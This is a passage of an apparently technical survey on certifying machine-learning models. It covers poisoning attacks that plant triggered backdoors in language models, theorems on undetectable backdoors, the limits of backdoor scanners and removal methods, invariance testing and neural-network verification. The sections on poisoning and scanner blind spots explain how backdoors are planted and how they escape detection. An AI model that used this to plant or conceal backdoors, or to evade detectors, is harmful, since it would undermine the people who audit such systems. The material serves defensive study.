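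They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, or about one token in 620,000. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

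Souly and colleagues also tested whether the result held for behaviours other than producing gibberish. They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The language-switching model stayed in English when given a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who tried such a phrase would not have noticed the hidden behaviour.

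These models are small by current standards, and the result may not extend to the largest ones. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Still, over a twentyfold range in the amount of training data, more clean text did not dilute the attack. This makes it harder to control a model through requirements on its data. Requirements on coverage or balance constrain the bulk of a data set, so a handful of documents can add a function without violating any of them.

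### The undetectability theorem

Failure to find a backdoor might only mean that nobody has yet built a good enough detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical detector can exist. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

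The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the company's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the classifier's size. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

In the black-box version, the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. This version works for any classifier and assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key. Under that assumption, the bank cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The guarantee does not hold if the bank can read the weights.

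In the white-box version, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. This result is much stronger, and it covers two simple kinds of model. One is Random Fourier Features, a 2007 method that passes the input through randomly chosen wave functions and trains a simple model on the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. For Random Fourier Features, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU network, they assume the hardness of sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but a working detector for either model would disprove the corresponding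 one.

Under this definition, any efficient certification check approves white-box backdoored classifiers almost as often as clean ones from the same training method, because otherwise its approvals could be used to tell them apart. A check that never approves a backdoored classifier must therefore also refuse nearly every clean one.

These results concern a dishonest trainer. The theorem does not show that honest training ever produces a backdoor, or that accidental behaviour is equally hard to find. Its white-box version also does not cover the deep networks in ordinary use. A recent preprint, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), claims a white-box guarantee for standard image networks, again under a computational hardness assumption.

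Attackers who can only supply poisoned examples are in a weaker position than the dishonest company. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose only influence on training is through the labels that mark some examples as triggers. If the attack works, training on those examples has produced a model that recognises new triggers, so the training procedure can learn the trigger rule. A defender who holds as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

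However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not provide. Kaneko's result therefore helps an investigator who has already seen the backdoor at work, perhaps after an incident, but not a certifier who doesn't know whether there is one.

### What scanners find

TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tried to find backdoors in finished models without access to the training data. In each round, research teams submitted software that rated how likely a model was to contain a backdoor, and evaluators ran it on models the teams had not seen. Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models when there are similar models for comparison, and it works less well on large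 ones. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that pushes the model towards one particular output, and treats an unusually effective change as a sign of a backdoor.

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in some of the rounds. The AUC measures how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

| Models scanned | Date | Best AUC |
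|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models depends on how reliably the backdoors worked. Each backdoored model in that round had to give the planted response in more than 95 per cent of the cases where the trigger was present. The evaluators later ran the best submissions from four teams, all with an AUC of 1.00, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a similar test on question-answering models the median drop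 in AUC was less than 0.05. But a backdoor that works one time in three is still an unintended function, and it may be enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is consistent and small. ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, looks for a patch of limited shape, on the assumption that attackers in the physical world can stick a patch on an object but can't easily alter a whole scene. It averaged 94 per cent accuracy on 594 models from the programme. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that ODSCAN's accuracy on attacks that affect the whole scene was 50 per cent in every setting tested. The paper's own scanner averaged 96.3 per cent on two of the combinations of data and network.

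Other detectors depend on the kind of response the trigger produces. BEAT checks whether a prompt disturbs a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and has a reported average AUC of 0.996. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it failed on backdoors that make a model misclassify text, because these do not affect refusals. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to make a model reproduce its memorised poisoned examples and looks for strings that recur in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure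 code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

A detector trained on one model can fail on others. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) trained detectors on records of AI agents' behaviour, using six language models. The detectors were 92.7 per cent accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2 per cent on the other five, which is no better than chance.

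Some methods find clues to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of one of the models in *Sleeper Agents*, whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked prompts about being deployed at the top of its list, although none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator could use such a list to decide what to examine next, much as an engineer uses a line of code that the tests did not run. An empty list would be weaker evidence than full test coverage, since nobody knows which backdoors the method misses.

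Suppose that one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. A certifier who scans 1,000 models will flag about 100 clean ones and probably the bad one, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models has a backdoor. A model that passes has about a one in 9,000 chance of containing a backdoor, down from one in 1,000. This reduction is useful, but it holds only for backdoors like those used to measure the 90 per cent detection rate.

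Many of the false alarms are partly correct. Reese and colleagues found that clean models develop "natural Trojans", shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like a planted backdoor. When this kind of scanner flags such a model, the result counts as an error because nobody tampered with the model. But a certifier wants to know whether the model has surplus behaviour and what harm it could do, whether or not anyone planted it, so for certification the alarm was correct.

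### Removal without detection

If a scan cannot show that a model has no backdoor, a developer can treat the model to disable any backdoor. Some removal methods work only if the defender knows the trigger. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes the defender can already construct triggered prompts. A certifier is more interested in methods that don't require this knowledge.

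One of these, SEAM, came out of TrojAI. It retrains the model on clean data with random labels until the model loses both its ability to do its task and any backdoor, and then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, in the hope that this will also remove an unknown one. The proposal is based on the observation that backdoors with different triggers can cause very similar changes inside a model if they serve the same task.

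TrojAI scored methods for removing backdoors by fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that the method removes multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it keeps. For a clean model, only the accuracy counts. The best image method that Reese and colleagues describe in detail corrects the network's internal activations as it runs. It cut the attack's success to 7 per cent and kept 96 per cent of the accuracy on backdoored models and 98 per cent on clean ones. Its fidelity was therefore 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, on backdoored models and 0.98 on clean ones, an average of 0.94. The method was trained on 288 networks, half of them with known backdoors, so it may do less well on an unfamiliar kind. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing is left.

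A proof would settle that, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives one for certain tasks. The idea comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit n, and gives a wrong answer on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three computations has a 15 per cent chance of hitting a bad input, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. As the user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero.

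The user never looks for the bad inputs. An attacker would gain nothing by corrupting the program's answer to x + y in particular, because the user never asks the program for x + y directly. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that is accurate on average but may contain a backdoor. They prove that their treatment produces essentially the same model whether or not the original had a backdoor. The defender doesn't need access to the weights and makes only assumptions about the model that can be checked directly. The treated model may still make mistakes, but an attacker cannot control which inputs they occur on.

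The proof requires an assumption about the true answers. One version assumes they are close to a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few yes-or-no inputs. Other versions assume they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, since Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every distribution of data.

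The developer then has to show that the treatment ran correctly and that the task has the assumed form. This replaces showing that a particular set of weights contains no trigger, which may be infeasible. Showing that the task has the assumed form means partly specifying the task. That may be possible for a model that predicts a physical quantity known to vary smoothly with a few measurements, but it is not possible for the runway network, which works from pixels.

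Another approach, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested in 2022, is to verify the training. The company would prove to the bank that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, with random numbers that the bank supplied or could check. This would rule out the backdoors in their white-box theorem, which require tampering only with the random numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the bank must know enough to specify the training. The proof also wouldn't rule out poisoned documents in the agreed data.

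## Testing whether irrelevant inputs change the output

A developer who suspects that the runway network relies on the grass verge can replace the grass in a runway image with gravel, run the network again and see whether the output changes. This doesn't require retraining the network or looking inside it. The same test would reveal the effect of the yellow square, but only if someone thought to try one.

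### Invariance and metamorphic relations

Let f be the model, x an input and t a change that should not matter, such as replacing grass with gravel. The model passes an invariance test on x if f(t(x)) = f(x). The tester repeats this on many inputs and reports the share of inputs for which the output changed. If the output is a number, exact equality is usually too strict, so the condition becomes |f(t(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε for some tolerance ε.

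The two-neuron network fails such a test at a = 0.2, where changing s from 0 to 1 raises the output. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, only that s should have no effect. At a = 1, the network passes when s changes from 0 to 0.5, so the result also depends on the inputs the tester starts from.

Ordinary testing needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, and many learned models have none for new inputs. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between the outputs of several runs. The simplest such relation is invariance, and others specify the direction in which the output may change. For example, with the gear up, a horn that sounds at one height should sound at every lower height. The horn program with the 16-bit integer breaks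 this rule because its horn sounds at 3,300 feet but not at 3,200. A tester who compared random pairs of heights would soon find the fault without knowing that the correct threshold is 1,000 feet.

Directional relations can have a tolerance too. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives the form f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε, where φ might add ten years to a patient's age. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care may then lower its estimate for the older patient by at most ε.

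### Changing the pixels and changing the cause

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a stricter property. Let Z be a factor that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except perhaps in cases that have probability zero. An invariance test edits the input directly, whereas this definition changes Z and uses the input that would have resulted.

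Darkening a noon image does not reproduce the picture the camera would have taken at 4 pm, when the sun is lower and the aircraft's own shadow might fall on the tarmac ahead. The difference matters for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a network to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centreline from images taken by a wing camera. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it in a flight simulator in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). In clear weather it did very well at noon and badly between 2 and 3 pm. The aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When the researchers switched off the rendering of shadows, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared.

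A single edit to text can likewise change several things that might affect the output. Testers of hiring software often replace a name typical of one group with one typical of another, but *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of language models in hiring, acknowledges that names also carry information about age, class and region. If the model then ranks the candidate differently, the swap alone doesn't show whether it responded to group, age, class or region.

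Nobody can check counterfactual invariance on collected data alone, because each photograph exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived a condition that can be tested on such data. When the label causes the input, as when the presence of a runway determines what the camera records, an invariant model's outputs must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. So the network should report a runway equally often in photographs of runways with and without grass. When the input causes the label, as when a review's text influences how many readers find it helpful, a different condition can apply. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and training a model to meet the wrong one may discard useful information.

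Equal recognition rates with and without grass are necessary but not sufficient to show that a network ignores the grass. Suppose it recognises 90 of 100 runways with grass and 90 of the same 100 without it. If the ten it misses without grass are all different from the ten it misses with grass, its answer depends on the grass for 20 of the 100 runways. A simulator can reveal this because it can render each runway both ways.

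### A test campaign for a runway detector

Suppose a network locates a runway's four corners in camera images during an aircraft's final approach, and other software computes the aircraft's position from those locations. The engineers want to know whether anything besides the runway affects the locations the network outputs.

They start by listing factors that should not matter, such as time of day, shadows and surrounding terrain. They leave out distance and glide slope (the angle of descent), which should change the output. For these two, they can instead write a directional relation, for example that the corners move apart as the aircraft gets closer. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes varying both quantities in a simulator to search for failures of such a detector. For the listed factors, the engineers choose six times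 of day, shadows on or off, and five kinds of terrain.

To make the pairs, they pick 400 aircraft positions. For each one, the simulator renders a base image at noon, with shadows, over grass, and then further images with something changed. Somebody has to check that each change leaves the correct answer the same, because snow that hides the runway's edges, for example, makes the corners impossible to find. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes a separate verdict for such cases, since a change that a program can carry out may still be invalid as a test. Repeating the tests with another image generator is also worthwhile, in case the network reacts to a peculiarity of the first. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a public data set for runway detection, combines several simulators and virtual globes, whereas earlier collections typically relied on a single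 generator.

The engineers then decide how far a corner may move before the output counts as changed. Even good detectors are slightly off. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports average errors between 0.5 and 10.6 pixels for six networks on an earlier version of LARD. If the near end of the runway is 45 metres wide and spans 150 pixels, one pixel corresponds to 0.3 metres. A landing that can tolerate an error of 0.9 metres then allows a corner to move by 3 pixels. Further out, where the same edge spans 30 pixels, 3 pixels correspond to 4.5 metres. The tolerance should therefore be set in metres and converted to pixels for each image.

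To learn how often the corners move when nothing relevant has changed, the engineers also render each base scene a second time with fresh sensor noise. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Change to the base scene | Pairs | Corners moved beyond the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sensor noise only | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |
| 4 pm instead of noon | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| Shadows off | 400 | 4 (1%) |
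| Desert instead of grass | 400 | 6 (1.5%) |
| 4 pm and desert | 400 | 52 (13%) |

With an acceptance limit of 2 per cent, the detector passes every test of a single change and fails the combination. The limit has to be based on what the aircraft does with a misplaced corner. Software that averages over several images could compensate for a 2 per cent failure rate if the errors varied from one image to the next. But desert stays in view for the whole approach, so the failures may instead mean that the position is wrong throughout one approach in fifty. The number of pairs also limits how low a failure rate the campaign can establish.

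The TaxiNet tests resembled this campaign, but Fremont and colleagues judged the whole system instead of comparing pairs of outputs. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Only 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 random runs met this requirement, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. When they replaced the network's estimate with the true position, the system met the requirement in every failed case they had found, so the network was at fault. Besides the shadow, they identified dim early-morning light and a place where another runway crosses as causes of failure. They had expected tyre marks to matter, but the effect was negligible.

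Retraining on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions, raised the share of successful runs to 82 per cent. Spreading the conditions more evenly raised it to 83 per cent and cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6 per cent, but the resulting model still couldn't handle the crossing.

### Results on language and vision models

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, the best-known set of such tests for language, in *Beyond Accuracy*. It combines invariance tests, directional tests and simple questions with known answers. They used it to test services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and counted a failure only if the answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

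| Change to a tweet about an airline | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Different person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Random web address or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

In a directional test, adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made Google's sentiment score more positive in 34.6 per cent of cases. A question-answering model was given sentences of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor. It wrongly chose the man in 89.1 per cent of cases, but when the sexes were swapped it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2 per cent.

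The tests also helped people who already tested carefully. Microsoft's own team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many faults it had not known about. In a two-hour experiment with 18 practitioners, those with the full method found 6.2 bugs worth fixing on average, versus 2.2 for those without it.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the largest recent study of this kind, applied 36 metamorphic relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 550,000 groups of related inputs. The models violated the relations in 18 per cent of the groups on average, and the rate ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the relation. GPT-4 did best, at 14 per cent. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method's error rate matters more here. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that about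 62 per cent of 937 violations checked by hand were real faults. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent by relation and task, and arose mostly because a supposedly harmless rewording can change the meaning.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points more accurate when the background came from the object's own class than when it came from a random class. The gap was 13 to 22 points for models trained only on the nine classes. For 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made the model name the background's class. Some reliance on backgrounds also helps, since models trained on unaltered photographs needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the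 images correctly.

More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps. However, a sixteenfold increase in training images raised accuracy and left the gap about the same. Training on random backgrounds nearly removed the gap but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Newer models that take both images and text still rely on context. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one on images that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model wrongly identified the object as present in 56 to 65 per cent of them, and further training to correct this lowered the rate to between 12 and 23 per cent.

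### From passed tests to absence of reliance

Passing every test would show that the runway detector relies on the runway alone only if the engineers' list of factors were complete. Few people would have thought to list the metal token that identified the hospital in the chest X-rays. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The commercial services correctly classed sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but this showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests."

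A failed test can also mislead, because editing leaves traces. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, one ImageNet model scored 96.2 per cent on original photographs, 82.3 per cent on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and 76.3 per cent on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 19.9 points between the originals and the random backgrounds, but 13.9 of those points were lost even when the new background matched the object's class. Rough edges around the pasted objects probably explain part of the 13.9-point loss.

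Xiao and colleagues also chose not to use generative software to fill the gap left by a removed object. Such software might have learned that a hole in a flower usually contains an insect, and put one there. Image generators have improved greatly since then, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that unambiguous counterfactual images, such as an animal in an unusual colour, remain difficult to produce. The rejected attempts were consistent with a bias towards familiar combinations. The original test images can carry irrelevant signals too. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that changing colours, lighting, objects or backgrounds in the images used by gender-bias benchmarks shifted the measured bias.

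Factors also interact, as 4 pm and desert did in the invented campaign. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky. At 2 pm the opposite was true, so an average over the day could have hidden the effect of clouds. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that a simulated aircraft following TaxiNet left the runway in the morning but not at night from one starting point, and at night but not in the morning from another. In the first case, a marking caused the network to make errors by day but was barely visible in the dark.

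Language models have the same problem in hiring tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple instruction against bias, which had seemed sufficient in earlier studies, no longer removed the bias when prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups in tests that included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

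Engineers can test every combination when there are few irrelevant factors. The runway campaign has 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 combinations for each position, or 24,000 images for all 400 positions. Changing one factor at a time from the base scene tests only ten of the other 59 combinations. With ten factors at five settings each, there are almost ten million combinations for every position, so the engineers have to sample.

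Exact invariance may also be the wrong requirement. The runway network that makes the best use of its training data is less confident when the grass and the painted markings disagree, so a test that allows no change in confidence would reject it. The tolerance in an invariance test therefore partly reflects what the designers want.

Finally, a model can pass by ignoring its input. A detector that always reported the same four corners would be invariant to time of day, shadows and terrain. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found something close to this in a small model, Qwen-3B. The researchers asked it to count things in familiar images, such as an animal's legs, and then edited the images so that the count changed. The model answered 138 questions correctly before the edit, and it gave the same answer to 131 of them afterwards. An invariance test would record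 those 131 answers as passes. A campaign therefore also needs pairs of images for which the output should change, such as a pair in which the runway is shifted to one side.

### Explanation methods and unlisted factors

Explanation methods can reveal factors that nobody listed, as heatmaps did with the source tag on the horse photographs. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such methods work reliably for users who don't know what to look for.

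They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they ran what was effectively an invariance test. They added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the signal's class. They considered a model to rely on the signal if more than 85 per cent moved, and to be normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

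They then tried heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept methods measure how much an answer depends on concepts the user names, and training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced an answer. Heatmaps highlighted a visible tag when the test image contained it, but all of them had trouble with the blur. They also highlighted the tag somewhat in models that did not use it, so they could raise false alarms. Concept methods gave fewer false alarms but could reveal a signal only if the user had named it.

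In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for use. Participants who had not been warned about the signals gave models with a shortcut a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Even among participants who had been warned, only those with the concept method clearly rejected these models, with a median rating of 2.

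Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain information about the shortcut even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier trained to tell explanations of models with a shortcut from those of normal models. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time from heatmaps and 80 to 89 per cent from influential training images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't help a certifier much, because somebody had to know each signal in advance to train the classifier on 70 models with the shortcut and 70 without it. The defender in Kaneko's work on backdoors likewise needed examples of the trigger.

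More recent tools present the evidence in a form that is easier to read. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction to particular regions of particular training images, and reports that this exposes shortcuts based on small patches that conventional methods miss. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a program that looks for sounds that recur in explanations of a model's predictions. Of five spurious sounds planted in the training data, the models learned four as shortcuts. The program clearly identified three of these and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms, but five planted sounds are too few to show how often it would miss one.

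A false alarm does little harm if engineers follow it up with an invariance test, rendering the runway scene with and without the suspected feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first adds a step that takes less work. It checks each candidate feature on real examples that contain the feature but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. Suppose that half of the 500 images in which the background contradicted the label show taxiways bordered by grass. The runway network calls all 250 of these taxiways runways, and makes no such mistake on the 4,750 taxiways without grass. That difference justifies making paired images. But the check needs a candidate feature and real examples that contain it, so it cannot test for the yellow square, which appears in no held-out image.

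## What formal proof and failure-free testing can exclude

A formal proof could cover even the yellow square, because it holds for every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has photographed or thought of. Neural network verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. The user supplies a trained network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. The verifier returns a proof that the property holds for every input in the region, or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output lacks the property. If it runs out of time, it returns no answer.

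### How a verifier works

The simplest method feeds ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The neuron described earlier, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, passes on 4 when its inputs are 3 and 1. Suppose sensor noise can move each input by up to 0.1. The sum is smallest when the first input is at its lowest and the second, which has a negative weight, is at its highest, which gives 2 × 2.9 − 1.1 − 1 = 3.7. It is largest in the opposite case, giving 2 × 3.1 − 0.9 − 1 = 4.3. These two calculations prove that the neuron stays on and passes on a number between 3.7 and 4.3 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs within the noise range.

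In a larger network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs of the next, and they soon become wider than the true ranges. For example, the two-neuron network computes ReLU(a + s) + ReLU(a − s). If a lies between 0.5 and 1 and s between −0.4 and 0.4, each neuron's sum lies between 0.1 and 1.4, so adding the two ranges puts the output between 0.2 and 2.8. The true output is 2a, which lies between 1 and 2. Adding the ranges loses the fact that s raises one neuron by as much as it lowers the other. Better verifiers carry formulas in a and s through the network, so s cancels here.

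When a neuron can be either on or off within the region, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In the original example, a lies between 0.1 and 1 and s between −1 and 1. The neurons cannot both be off, because their sums add up to 2a, which is positive. In the other three cases the output is 2a, a + s or a − s. None of these can exceed 2, so the verifier can prove that the output never does. If the user asks for a proof that the output stays within 0.1 of 2a, the verifier will find a counterexample such as a = 0.2 and s = 1. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools in the field's annual contest have converged on this combination of linear formulas and case-splitting, running on graphics processors.

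### A collision-avoidance network

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, summarises his study with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev of a Boeing network that steers an aircraft around other traffic. The network learned in a simulator, where it was penalised for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded for returning to the planned route. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output, which sets a turn of up to three degrees per second to either side. It had already flown in a controlled test with two light aircraft.

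The three engineers wanted to know whether the network could let the aircraft pass from a safe distance to an unsafe one. Analysing whole flights would have involved non-linear equations of motion, so they looked only at the moment when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If both fly at the same speed and the other aircraft is on the right, the distance shrinks over the next second whenever the network turns its aircraft right by more than the difference between the two headings. This condition is linear, as their verifier, Marabou, required. They left out headings more than three degrees apart, because the network's choice cannot change the outcome in those cases.

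For every direction of the other aircraft that the engineers sampled, Marabou found violations in which the network could have kept its distance but did not. The engineers also specified the manoeuvre they expected in each of six encounters. The network always made the expected manoeuvre in only one, turning away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. In a separate check, changing the inputs by 0.02, where most inputs have a full range of 1 or 2, switched the network from a hard left turn to a right turn. The engineers suspected that the simulated training had rarely reached the 2,000-metre boundary.

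The favourable result, the proof for parallel flight, holds only for the angle to the destination that the engineers chose. They fixed this angle in each query because three of the inputs are related through a sine, which Marabou could not represent.

### Proving a property and proving absence

A single counterexample shows that a network has an unintended function. A proof is harder to interpret, because there are two claims that it might support:

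1. No input in the region violates property P.
2. The network does nothing in the region beyond its intended function.

Let S(x) be the set of acceptable outputs for an input x, and let Q(x) be the set of outputs that satisfy every property the verifier has proved. The proofs show that the network's output lies in Q(x) for every input in the regions they cover. To conclude that the output always lies in S(x), we also need Q(x) to lie inside S(x) for every x, and the regions to include every input the system will meet.

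The two-neuron network shows that a verifier can prove sensible properties of a model that still has an unintended function. The network's required output, 2a, runs from 0.2 to 2 and rises with a, so an engineer could ask a verifier to prove that the output always stays in that range and never falls when a rises. Both properties hold for the faulty network, yet it gives 1.2 instead of 0.4 at a = 0.2 and s = 1. Checking the earlier requirement that s have no effect would expose the fault, if the engineer thought to include it.

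In some applications the properties can determine the whole behaviour. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, by Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes a collision-avoidance system that takes its advice to pilots from a large lookup table. The table can be too big for the aircraft's computer, so engineers have compressed it into a neural network. The table records S(x) for every entry, and only the situations between entries need a rule. Engineers have used verifiers to compare such a network with its table region by region. If the two never differ, the network has no function that the table lacks. The table may contain advice that nobody wanted, since an optimisation program produced it, but engineers can look up its entries.

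Cofer counts such systems among those for which developers "may actually be able to demonstrate absence of unintended functionality". Their inputs are a few well-defined sensor readings with known limits, not images. He also observes that they could be built without a network, which only saves memory or computing time, so the demonstration is most feasible where machine learning isn't necessary.

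### The cost of a proof

Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Such a method would also give efficient solutions to a large family of other problems that have lacked them for decades.

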